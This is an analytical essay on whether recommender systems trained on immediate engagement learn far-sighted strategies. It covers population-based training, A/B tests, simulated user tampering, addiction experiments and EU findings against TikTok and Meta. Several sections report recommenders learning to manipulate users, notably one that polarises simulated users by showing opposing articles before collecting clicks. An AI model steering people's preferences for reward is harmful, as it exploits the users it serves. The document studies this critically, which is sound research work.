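A platform could train its recommender on immediate reward alone to keep it from planning ahead, but this doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour. Krueger and colleagues showed this with a simple game in which a learner cooperates or defects at each step, and its reward depends on both its current and its previous choice.

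| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 but raises the next by 1, so the benefit comes later, as it does when building a habit. Always cooperating gives an average reward of 0 per step, while always defecting gives −0.5. But a learner with γ = 0 should ignore the next reward and defect, and learners that Krueger and colleagues trained with a standard method almost always defected.

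The researchers then added population-based training, a common way of tuning machine learning systems that trains many learners in parallel. After every interval of T steps, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. In this experiment, the researchers ranked learners only by their reward on the last step of the interval. Learners that had been cooperating tended to score higher on that step because their earlier cooperation raised their later reward, so they were more likely to be copied. With large populations, many learners ended up cooperating, although each still learned from immediate reward alone. Larger populations and shorter intervals both made cooperation more common.

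One explanation is that the outer loop works on a longer timescale than the learners inside it. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a different outer loop, which maximised the total reward over T steps. It produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1, as expected. But population-based training had produced cooperation even at T = 1, so something else must have contributed.

The researchers suspected a misleading correlation. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a step ago, so cooperation tends to appear in the data alongside the higher rewards that earlier cooperation earned. To check, they used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, with γ = 0 and no outer loop. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

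The same thing could happen in a feed. Suppose that watching serials makes people keener to watch the next night, and that a platform shows many serials in some months and few in others. In the serial-heavy months, serials get a lot of watch time, partly because people saw serials the night before. If the data doesn't record how keen each person already was, a ranker trained on all the months together will attribute the effect of last night's serial to tonight's. It will then favour serials partly for their delayed effect, although its reward covers only tonight.

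Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. At each step a user arrives, with loyal types of user arriving more often, and a small neural network chooses the topic of the top article. The researchers scored the network on how accurately it predicted what the user would click. Showing a user a topic always makes that user's type more interested in it, and a type's loyalty rises or falls with its interest in the top article. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training, using 20 learners and an interval of 10 steps, and 20 trials without it.

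Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made the audience and its interests change faster, and changed those interests more overall. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The researchers had built this drift into the simulation, so the results show only that an outer loop such as population-based training can speed it up and increase it. At the same level of accuracy, population-based training came with more drift when accuracy was above 60 per cent and less drift when it was below.

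As a countermeasure, they tried "context swapping", which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner receives any later reward from its actions. This nearly eliminated the extra cooperation in the game, although with 10 learners and T = 1, up to 20 per cent of actions were still cooperative. It did not work well in the news simulation.

### A/B tests as an outer loop

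Platform staff do something similar to population-based training by hand. They run several versions of a recommender on different groups of users, compare the results after a few weeks and keep the best version. An A/B test usually keeps each user in the same group throughout, which is the opposite of context swapping. A version that builds habits in the first week is still serving the same people in the fourth, so its results improve if they come back more often.

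The result of a test can depend on which measure staff use. Suppose one version runs the 20-day campaign from the earlier example, which cuts use from 30 minutes a day to 15 and then raises it to 40. Over a 28-day test, each user in the control group spends 840 minutes on the app, and each user in the campaign group spends 20 × 15 + 8 × 40 = 620. Staff who compare totals will reject the campaign. Staff who compare only the last week will see 280 minutes for the campaign group and 210 for the control group, and may adopt it. Population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' game also judged learners by their reward at the end of the interval. In practice, staff would probably stop a test that halved people's use, so a campaign with a smaller early loss would have a better chance of surviving.

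Staff at Pinterest have acted on outcomes that come long after the reward. Their first penalty for abandoned Pins used the same one-second limit for everyone. Overall results on the home feed improved, but over a longer period, less regular users became less engaged and less likely to return. The team lowered the limit for these users to half a second, tuned the weight of the penalty and ran a month-long test, in which the trends for daily and weekly active users were positive for both regular and less regular users. Neither version of the penalty included a reward for returning, but staff took returning into account when they decided which version to keep.

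Pinterest also sets the weights on the ranker's predictions separately from the ranker's training, using an automated search tool. Wang and colleagues say they choose weights that improve measures related to retention without changing immediate engagement. Pinterest's rankings therefore depend on weights chosen for their effect on retention, even though the ranker predicts only what happens within a session.

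This outer loop optimises much more weakly than the training inside it. Training adjusts a model using billions of examples, while an A/B test selects from a few versions and can keep a habit-building strategy only if one of them already contains it. Krueger and colleagues' results also suggest that far-sighted behaviour is less likely to emerge with a small population and long intervals.

But product teams choose which variations to test. Pinterest's team screened hundreds of candidate signals for their link with sustained use, then tested the most promising ones. A redesign of the data system later cut the time needed to turn an idea for a new reward into an experiment from about three weeks to two days. The tests themselves still take weeks, but teams that can prepare them faster can run more at once, which is the equivalent of a larger population. Wang and colleagues say the new system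 also makes it practical to explore rewards that span several days or include return visits. With such a reward, the ranker itself would be optimized for results beyond the current session.

### What an outsider would need to know

To state a system's effective horizon, someone outside the company would need to know:

- what the platform counts as reward, and how long after a recommendation it stops counting
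- how many steps a typical user takes in a day, and the discount factor per step or per hour
- where the training sequences end, for example at the end of a session or when the user searches for something
- whether the system estimates the value of later states, so that credit can pass from one session to the next
- whether it simulates future responses before choosing an item
- how often the platform retrains it, and which recommenders produced the logs
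- which other stages, such as a separate ranker, decide what users finally see
- which measures decide the outcome of A/B tests and the tuning of weights, how long the tests run, whether users stay in one group, and whether staff compare totals or final weeks.

Pinterest has published more of these details than most of the companies discussed here. Wang and colleagues define γ without giving its value, but this matters little because the sum of rewards stops when the session ends, within minutes. Pinterest chooses which rewards to keep by running tests that last three to four weeks, thousands of times as long as a ten-minute session. No single figure describes Pinterest's horizon, because the ranker optimises strongly over one session while the company selects much more weakly over about a month. A month is shorter than the 50 days the example campaign needs to make up its losses, but it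 is long enough to favour rewards that build a habit quickly or with little loss of engagement.

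## Whether a learning system would find the long-term strategy

A recommender may never learn the optimal strategy. To learn the 20-day campaign in the earlier example, it would first need evidence from training that the campaign increases long-term reward. In several simulations, learning systems have found strategies that give up clicks now for more clicks later, but finding such strategies on a real platform is much harder.

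### A recommender that learned to polarise its users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) trained a reinforcement learner to recommend political articles to simulated users. They start from a causal diagram like the one Everitt and colleagues drew, but extended over many steps. The recommender's state is a record of recent recommendations and clicks. Each recommendation affects the next state, and the reward depends on how the state changes.

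They then add a variable for the user's opinions and interests, which the recommender never observes. In their example, two students have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Hidden interests therefore affect later clicks. Reading can also change those interests, so there is a path from a recommendation through the user's interests to later reward.

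Kasirzadeh and Evans call a recommender's use of this path "user tampering". Tampering is *learnable* if the recommender could raise its reward by changing the user's interests. The recommender *exploits* it if its learned policy differs anywhere from the one the same training would have produced on users whom recommendations couldn't change.

In the simulation, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Three click probabilities describe the user, one for each type of source. A "strong left" user starts at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for the other two. There are also a moderate left user, a centrist and two right-wing users who mirror the left-wing ones. Each right-wing article shown to a left-wing user multiplies their probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the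 probability capped at 0.75. Right-wing users respond to left-wing articles in the same way, and the centrist never changes. The rule loosely follows research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

The recommender receives a reward of 1 for each click. The discount factor is 0.999, so a click on the last article counts for 97 per cent as much as a click on the first. The recommender's state records only how many articles from each source were shown and how many were clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans used the simplest form of Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every action in every state, because it provably converges to the best policy. Deep Q-learning, which they consider more practical at industrial scale, has no such guarantee and might not have found the long-term strategy.

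With left-wing users, the trained recommender went through three stages. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested them with left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely click on. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and didn't use a polarising strategy with the centrist user. The same three stages appeared with four users who were not included in its training.

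Suppose, for example, that the factor is always 1.2. Showing the strong left user a right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks, because the chance of a click is 0.1 instead of 0.4. It also raises the chance of a click on every later left-wing article from 0.4 to 0.48, so the recommender makes up the loss within four articles. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average, while four right-wing articles followed by 26 left-wing ones would get 19.9. Over a long session, polarising this user increases expected discounted clicks at any γ above about 0.79, which is an effective horizon of only five steps.

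Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained recommender with a simple policy that recommends at random for ten steps and then sticks to the source with the best click rate so far. The simple policy earned a similar reward. They conclude that safer policies can do about as well, even though repeated training runs kept producing the polarising one. But the simple policy also polarises users by accident, and gets much of the benefit of doing so. About three of its ten random recommendations to a left-wing user come from the right-wing source, and with a factor of 1.2, three are enough to raise the click probability from 0.4 to about 0.7.

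Their definition of exploiting is also broad enough to include a recommender that only follows changes in a user's interests. If those interests can change, the same record of clicks may call for a different recommendation later, because the user has probably changed by then. The second stage is better evidence of steering, because the recommender keeps showing articles that, given the information it has, the user will probably ignore. Training a second learner with the factor fixed at 1 would test this directly, since the second stage should then disappear.

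### Clicks on things people did not prefer at first

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, measured how far recommenders draw clicks away from what users initially preferred. Before making any recommendations, they show each simulated user every item on its own, record the probability of a click, and count the items with the highest probabilities as the user's favourites. They then track the overall click rate, the share of clicks that go to those favourites, and the "preference shift", which runs from 0 if the user's ranking of favourites stays the same to 1 if it changes completely.

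For a single list of items, they combine the first two measures into a manipulation score. Let C be the click rate and F the share of clicks on favourites. The subscript D marks the list under test, and U marks an unbiased list, which orders the same items by initial preference:

score = exp( max[(F_U − F_D)/(F_U + F_D), 0] + max[(C_D − C_U)/(C_D + C_U), 0] )

A score of 1 means no manipulation. But the score exceeds 1 if either term is positive, so a list that gets more clicks without drawing any away from favourites would wrongly count as somewhat manipulative.

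In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues used a model of user clicks fitted to real search logs. A program that tried every order of five items and kept the one with the most expected clicks raised the click rate from 20 to 23 per cent, while the share of clicks on favourites fell from 84 to 55 per cent. One way it gained clicks was by putting a mediocre item first, which made the items after it look better and required no planning beyond the current list.

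Two other experiments followed users over several rounds.

| Simulated users | Recommender | Click rate | Clicks on initial favourites | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Unbiased | 36% | 67% | 0.002 |
| Invented | Click predictor that ignores recent clicks | 37% | 53% | 0.007 |
| Invented | Click predictor that uses recent clicks | 38% | 32% | 0.014 |
| Invented | Planner | 39% | 28% | 0.020 |
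| Fitted to game logs | Unbiased | 44% | 100% | 0.65 |
| Fitted to game logs | Click predictor that ignores recent clicks | 46% | 69% | 0.76 |
| Fitted to game logs | Click predictor that uses recent clicks | 49% | 61% | 0.77 |
| Fitted to game logs | Reinforcement learner | 55% | 57% | 0.77 |

The simulated users have limited time, and high-quality items use up less of it. The planner estimates how many clicks it would get over the remaining rounds by staying with each topic. It got fewer clicks than the unbiased recommender in the first nine rounds and more from the tenth onwards, so it did give up early engagement to gain more later. But the researchers had given it the average quality of each topic, so it calculated the strategy without having to discover it. It also moved users towards better items, which many of them might welcome.

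The click predictors in this experiment did not plan. They learned to predict clicks from logs, half of which the planner had produced, and the one that used recent clicks behaved much like the planner. A recommender can therefore learn a long-term strategy from its training data even if its own objective does not favor that strategy.

The second set of users comes from a model fitted to logs from games by the Chinese company NetEase. The reinforcement learner was trained on this model, but its reward was the number of clicks on a single list, so it had no incentive to plan across lists. The preference shift was already 0.65 under the unbiased recommender, so most of the change came without any attempt to raise clicks. Zhu and colleagues conclude that real users can be manipulated. But their evidence comes from a model of users, and a learner may exploit the model's errors as well as real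 human weaknesses.

### Users built to be influenced

Critics can object that these simulations assume what they set out to show. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, opposing articles reliably polarise people, the effect is immediate, nobody leaves in annoyance and nothing outside the feed changes anyone's mind. The recommender can also start again with a fresh copy of the same five users as often as it needs to. The researchers gave the recommender a way to increase its reward by changing users and chose an algorithm that converges to the best policy, so it is unsurprising that the recommender found this strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that the simulation contributes less to understanding how tampering would appear in practice.

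The simulation shows that a recommender can learn to change users' opinions without being programmed to persuade anyone and without an explicit representation of opinions. From counts of articles and clicks, the recommender learned which users it could change, which direction to push them in and when to start collecting the reward. Such strategies are therefore hard to rule out by checking that a platform's engineers never intended them, or that its software has no model of beliefs.

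Recent studies simulate users in more detail. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) uses large language models (LLMs) as users and gives each a persona, a memory and a way to reflect on what it has seen. It measures how diverse their feeds are and how concentrated the recommender's choices become, but these measures don't show whether a planner would find a harmful strategy. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a model of users that can be used to train recommenders. When the researchers changed five-star ratings in a user's history to one star, the predicted engagement changed. They also compared the total rewards of several recommenders over ten turns. Ten turns might be enough to polarise Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated users, but far too few to form a habit that takes weeks to develop.

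More elaborate simulated users are not necessarily more realistic. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) compared a chronological feed with two recommenders, with LLMs as users. Curated feeds could increase engagement, but the effect was hidden when the simulated users were already taking as many actions as the simulation allowed. It was also weaker when prompts asked them to behave realistically, and it varied with the size of the LLM. Xu and colleagues, whose short-video simulator was discussed earlier, found that an LLM without special training showed no fatigue from watching, even when they prompted it to imitate addictive behaviour. Fatigue appeared only after they trained the LLM with a reward fitted to real logs, so a recommender trained on simulated users without this step would learn that users never burn out.

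### Why good and bad items look alike

A real platform has to find long-term effects in noisy data. Suppose people watch a clip for 60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 60 seconds. One kind of misleading clip holds them for 5 seconds longer than an ordinary one, but shortens the watch time of each of the next 1,000 clips by 0.01 seconds. That loss adds up to 10 seconds, so the platform would be better off without the misleading clip.

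The immediate gain is easy to detect. After about 1,150 showings of each kind of clip, the 5-second difference is twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. The later loss is much harder to detect, because total watch time over 1,000 clips has a standard deviation of about 1,900 seconds even if watch times vary independently from clip to clip. The 10-second loss would need about 288,000 showings of each kind to reach the same threshold, 250 times as many.

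A large platform has that much data, but it needs that much for every kind of clip and user it wants to tell apart. The calculation also leaves out that the recommender can't observe a user's underlying satisfaction and has to infer it from behaviour, as Mladenov and colleagues point out. If two users have the same recent history but differ in satisfaction, the recommender treats them alike, and its estimate of an item's long-term value averages over both. The estimate depends on which older policy produced the logs, because that policy determined how satisfied each user was.

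More data of the same kind doesn't remove this error, and looking further ahead can make it worse. Suppose the recommender's summary of a user's history leads to predictions of the next state that are off by at most a small amount ε. Mladenov and colleagues show that the error in an item's long-term value can then be as large as

ε × r_max / (1 − γ)²

where r_max is the largest possible reward in one step. With r_max = 1 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99. The total reward at stake also grows, from 10 to 100, but the limit on the error goes from 1 per cent of it to 10 per cent. The recommender may choose the wrong item whenever the true difference between the two best items is less than twice the error. These are worst cases, and actual errors may be much smaller.

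Mladenov and colleagues demonstrated the problem with their Choc-Kale model, in which Choc gets more immediate engagement and Kale raises satisfaction. Even when satisfaction was fully observable, the two items had similar long-term values, because a single recommendation changes satisfaction very little. When the researchers added noise to the satisfaction readings and trained ten Q-learners, the estimated values became practically indistinguishable except at the highest levels of satisfaction, and the resulting policies were very poor.

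A recommender that can't detect a slow loss of trust will keep showing clickbait even if its γ is high enough to penalise it. Similarly, if it can't detect the slow growth of a habit, it won't learn to encourage one.

### Making slow effects easier to learn

Mladenov and colleagues propose "advantage amplification", which makes the recommender keep doing the same thing for longer so that its effects add up. In the watch-time example, ten misleading clips in a row would reduce later viewing by about 100 seconds, while the noise in the total would stay about the same. The platform could then detect the loss with about 2,900 runs of each kind, a hundredth of the 288,000 it needed before.

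In the simplest version, the recommender chooses an action and repeats it for k steps. This multiplies the difference in value between two actions by up to

(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

which is 4.9 for k = 5 and γ = 0.99. In practice the difference grows by less, because the user's state drifts during the k steps and the recommender can't respond. If the value of an action can change by at most L in one step, repeating actions costs no more than 2kL/(1 − γ) in total value. The method therefore suits slow-moving states best, since L is then small.

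The other version imposes a fictitious penalty each time the recommender switches actions. The recommender then keeps repeating an action until the expected gain from switching exceeds the penalty. This is more flexible, because a sudden large change in the user can still justify an immediate switch.

In tests on the noisy Choc-Kale model, repeating each action for several steps improved the learned policies by a factor of up to almost 2 at γ = 0.99. Switching penalties helped less, and setting them too high gave worse results than having none. Repeating actions gave a comparable improvement in a second test, where users chose among seven items and the recommender could only nudge them towards one.

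Mladenov and colleagues suspect that repetition also helps by producing better training data. If the recommender explores by picking Choc or Kale at random at every step, the choices mostly cancel out, and the running score that determines satisfaction has a standard deviation of only about 2.3 on its scale of −10 to 10. If it repeats each random choice five times, the standard deviation doubles to about 4.7. The training data then includes many more very satisfied or very dissatisfied users, from whom the recommender can learn what a long run of either item does.

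Amplification works on any slow effect that changes the reward. In the Choc-Kale model, it helps the recommender learn that Kale is worth showing. If cliffhangers slowly built a habit that increased viewing, showing them for a whole week would also make that effect easier to detect. A platform that adopted amplification to reduce clickbait could therefore remove one of the obstacles that had kept its recommender from learning to build habits.

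The month-long A/B tests described earlier have a similar effect, because they hold a policy fixed over thousands of clips and so can detect slow effects that don't show up in the response to any single clip.

### Sequences missing from the logs

A learner also needs examples of the strategy, or at least of its parts. Suppose a recommender has a 1 in 100 chance of showing a habit-building clip at each step. It will show three in a row about once in a million attempts, which is common enough on a large platform. It will practically never show twenty in a row, because the chance is 1 in 10⁴⁰. If the habit forms only after the twentieth clip in a row, the logs contain no evidence that showing the first nineteen has any benefit.

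Random exploration tends to miss habits that appear all at once, but many effects are more gradual, which makes them easier to find by trial and error. Each opposing article that Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender showed made later clicks a little more likely. The recommender could therefore learn that showing one such article increased later clicks, then two, and so on, without having to find a complete polarising campaign by chance. On a real platform, though, an effect spread over many small steps is also harder to distinguish from noise.

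Platforms have good reasons to explore less than a simulated learner does. Zhu and colleagues note that random recommendations can annoy users and cost revenue, and that companies can avoid this by training on fixed logs. A recommender trained that way has little evidence about sequences that no earlier policy produced, and if it overestimates their value, it can't correct the error until the company deploys it. Many training methods therefore keep the new policy close to the old one, which makes a long, unfamiliar campaign even less likely.

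A learner can partly overcome this by combining pieces of different users' histories. If some users' logs show how a weak habit becomes moderate, and others' show how a moderate habit becomes strong, the learner can estimate the value of the whole sequence even though no single user went through it. This works only if the learner can estimate how strong each person's habit is. Otherwise, it may join the histories of people who were never in the same state.

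The logs may also contain a complete strategy that people designed. A studio may have ended every episode of a series on a cliffhanger, or a product team may have scheduled a notification for ten o'clock every night. The recommender then only has to learn that these sequences lead to high reward. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that this could happen easily. In the experiment with users fitted to game logs, click predictors drew more clicks away from initial favourites when more of their training data came from the reinforcement learner. The predictors that used recent clicks were the most sensitive to the source of the data. When most of it came from the unbiased recommender, these predictors were less manipulative than the ones that ignored recent clicks.

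### Which obstacles are likely to weaken?

A short horizon is the easiest obstacle to remove, since an engineer can raise γ or predict an outcome further into the future. The table compares how three kinds of investment would affect each obstacle.

| Obstacle | More data | A better user model | A longer-term metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement varies at random | Helps | Helps if it explains some of the variation | Little help |
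| The user's state is hidden | Little help if the new data leave out the same things | Helps most | Helps if the metric reveals something about the state |
| Logs lack long sequences | Helps only if the data are more varied | Helps if it predicts responses to new sequences correctly | No help |
| Later rewards count for too little | No help | No help | Helps |

A good user model would remove the most obstacles at once. With one, a recommender could try twenty cliffhangers in a row on simulated users, millions of times, without losing any real ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans's learner had this kind of unlimited practice. But a model fitted to logs without such sequences has to extrapolate how people would respond to them. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* accordingly presents its user model as a useful stand-in for reward and warns against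 treating it as an oracle.

With a long-term metric, a system can favour habit-forming items without searching for a sequence of recommendations that builds a habit. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a recommender by Maystre and colleagues that predicts how likely a user is to engage briefly with an item if the system recommends it. It also predicts the item's "stickiness", meaning how strong the user's future habit of listening to it will be. A system that ranks items partly by stickiness doesn't need to work out how habits form, because it can learn from past listening which items people kept returning to. Maystre and colleagues expect such habits to contribute to long-term satisfaction. A habit of returning to a good podcast may well do so, but a prediction of future listening doesn't distinguish that habit from one the listener would like to break.

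People who listen to a certain show every day may already have been keen listeners, so the show may not have caused the habit. Pinterest's findings about rabbit holes have the same limitation. To find out whether the show makes people listen more, the platform would have to recommend it to randomly chosen users and track their listening for weeks.

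## What has been measured on real users

There is good evidence that people overuse social media, some evidence about the role of ranking, and very little about planning horizons. Many people spend more time on social media than they would choose in advance, and researchers can measure how much more by giving them ways to cut down. To find out whether ranking causes this overuse, researchers have to change only the ranking. They would have to change only how far ahead a recommender plans to test whether it has learned to build users' habits to increase later reward.

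### Paying people to cut down

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and asked them to install an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study covered their combined use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers treat addiction as a habit combined with a self-control problem, and they tested for each separately.

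To test for a habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, this group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. If each day's use depended only on that day's temptations, the difference should have disappeared when the payments stopped.

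To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave some participants, again chosen at random, a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user couldn't override it immediately. The researchers offered no reward for setting limits, yet 78 per cent of the group set limits that constrained them and kept using them through the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks, which suggests they didn't expect to follow their own plans without it.

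Participants predicted fairly accurately how much less they would use the apps after the payments ended, so they knew that use builds a habit. Someone acting on that knowledge would have started cutting down when the payments were announced, to make the paid weeks easier. In the three weeks between the announcement and the first payment, participants' reduction in use was only 12 per cent of what full foresight would produce, and possibly zero. The consistent planner in Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction would have cut down much more, and would have had no use for the limits.

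Allcott and colleagues used these results in a model to estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of use, about 48 minutes a day. Of those, 22 minutes come directly from the experiment. The rest come from the model, in which each day's overuse strengthens the next day's habit, and depend on assumptions such as that the habit fades by a constant fraction. The estimate also assumes that the limits eliminate self-control problems completely. If they only reduce them, the true share is higher. Most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried also raised the estimate.

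Individuals differ widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief about the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes a day for 13 per cent. About 42 per cent didn't want to change how much they used their phones, and about 40 per cent wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

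The number of people who count as addicted depends heavily on the definition. In this sample, 84 per cent often or always had at least one experience that the researchers classed as a component of moderate addiction, and 41 per cent had at least one component of more severe addiction. Eken and colleagues cite estimates that problematic internet use affects 6 to 7 per cent of people worldwide. None of these figures can be compared with the 31 per cent, which is a share of minutes rather than people.

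The harm to wellbeing was modest. Paying people to cut down raised an overall index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from chance. The 2026 brief estimates that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year. It also cites estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to them, so people can overuse an app and still be better off with it.

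Allcott and colleagues changed what users could do but not the feeds themselves, so their experiment can't show how many of the 48 minutes are due to ranking. It also ran in 2020, before most platforms had short-video feeds, and did not include TikTok. Xu and colleagues' analysis of viewing logs, described earlier, covers short video but did not measure whether anyone wanted to stop.

### How long the habit lasted

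The payments experiment also provides a rough estimate of something the earlier models had to assume, which is how quickly a habit fades. The effect shrank from 19 minutes a day to 12 between one three-week period and the next, a fall of 37 per cent. At a constant rate, that is about 2.2 per cent a day, so the habit loses half its strength in about a month. (The steeper drop from 56 minutes to 19 says little about the habit, because most of the 56 came from the money.)

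For every minute that people cut while they were paid to use less, they cut another 0.55 minutes over the six weeks after the payments ended. If the effect kept fading at the same rate, they would cut nearly 0.4 minutes more after those six weeks. If extra use strengthens a habit as much as cutting back weakens it, an extra minute of use today would bring a platform almost another minute over the following months.

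A recommender can account for this only if its horizon is long enough. The table shows how much of the later use falls within a given time, assuming the habit fades by 2.2 per cent a day.

| Time after the extra use | Share of the resulting later use that falls within it |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 2% |
| 1 week | 14% |
| 4 weeks | 46% |
| 90 days | 86% |

Pinterest's ranker and AI VK's music recommender count rewards only within a session, so almost none of this later use affects their training. If they build habits that last for months, that is probably either a by-product or the result of staff choosing versions that did well in longer tests. A four-week test would capture nearly half of the effect of first-day use, but much less of the effect of use near the end of the test.

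This calculation rests on two averages from one experiment, and small errors in either would change the calculated fading rate considerably. The participants were also cutting down, and a habit may build more slowly or more quickly than it fades.

### What engagement ranking adds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* comes closer to isolating the effect of ranking. For each of 806 users in February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the user followed. Each user read both sets in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

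Users rated tweets in the engagement-ranked feed slightly higher overall than tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The anger expressed in tweets was 0.47 standard deviations higher in the engagement-ranked feed, and readers' own anger was 0.27 standard deviations higher.

The engagement feed left readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had predicted the rise in happiness but expected the other three emotions to fall, because platforms test their ranking algorithms for how well they retain users. Assuming that Twitter did select for retention, doing so evidently doesn't guarantee a pleasant feed.

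Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's twenty or so tweets by whether the user wanted more like them, and kept the top ten. This feed does well on stated preference by design, so its other properties are more informative. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and more happiness. As a side effect, it also contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

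Twitter's ranking at about that time predicted ten kinds of response to a tweet, such as replying, retweeting or staying on it for at least two minutes. All of these happen soon after the user sees the tweet, so a ranker doesn't need to plan ahead to favour political tweets that users would rather not see. This supports the view that myopic ranking does some harm, although staff may have chosen the weights on the ten predictions with later behaviour in mind.

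The study provides little evidence about clickbait. The survey had no question about whether a tweet had misled the user, and most of a tweet's content is visible in the feed, so a tweet can't mislead people about what they will get as easily as a video title can. The survey didn't measure regret either, because people can want to see fewer tweets of a certain kind without regretting the ones they read. A better experiment for clickbait would be to ask people after each video whether it was what the title led them to expect, and compare the answers under different rankings.

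### When the long-term effect differs

Twitter's internal experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, showed that people spend more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. The experiments don't show that the extra time is unwanted, because people might stay longer for tweets they like slightly better. To settle this, an experiment would have to measure both time spent and stated preference in the same users.

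An immediate reaction to a post may also not last. Users felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets from the engagement feed, by 0.17 standard deviations. But when Guess and colleagues (2023) experimented with the ranking on Facebook and Instagram, they found no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other political side, measured between two weeks and three months after the experiment began.

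The two results don't contradict each other, because the platforms differ. Together they suggest that researchers can't estimate long-term influence by adding up reactions to single posts. If the anger fades by the next morning, it leaves no lasting change for a recommender with a long horizon to exploit, and a myopic recommender already gets all the engagement the anger produces.

Milli and colleagues point out that when a platform changes the ranking for everyone, creators adapt and post different things. Guess and colleagues couldn't capture this effect, because an experiment on a small share of users leaves the supply of posts almost unchanged. In the click-bandit model described earlier, where creators decide how much to oversell, such an experiment would miss most of a new ranking's effect on clickbait.

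Early results can also mislead about how much people will use a platform. This happened with Pinterest's first penalty for abandoned Pins, which later discouraged less regular users. A platform that stops its tests after a few days would miss such effects.

### What regulators and a jury have found

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026, the European Commission accused TikTok of failing to do either (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender as addictive features, and said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often users opened it.

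TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reported.

The Commission made a similar case against Meta in July, in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It asked Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the legal basis for this is contestable and that the announcement is easier to understand as a strategic and symbolic act.

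In November, the European Commission made a preliminary finding against TikTok's recommender. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can harm people when the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* explains that a "not interested" button may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to what users say they want less of. The Commission suggested disabling viewing time as a signal. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*.

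All three findings are preliminary. The companies can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, and if it rules against them, it could fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission examined internal data and documents from both companies in the two addictive-design investigations, so its findings carry more weight than an outsider's guess. But it was assessing whether the companies had adequately assessed and reduced the risks, which doesn't require estimating how much overuse each feature causes. In its press releases, the Commission gives no such estimates and doesn't claim that either recommender plans ahead. A ranker that only predicts tonight's viewing from last night's is enough to produce the loop described in November, in which watching leads to more of the same.

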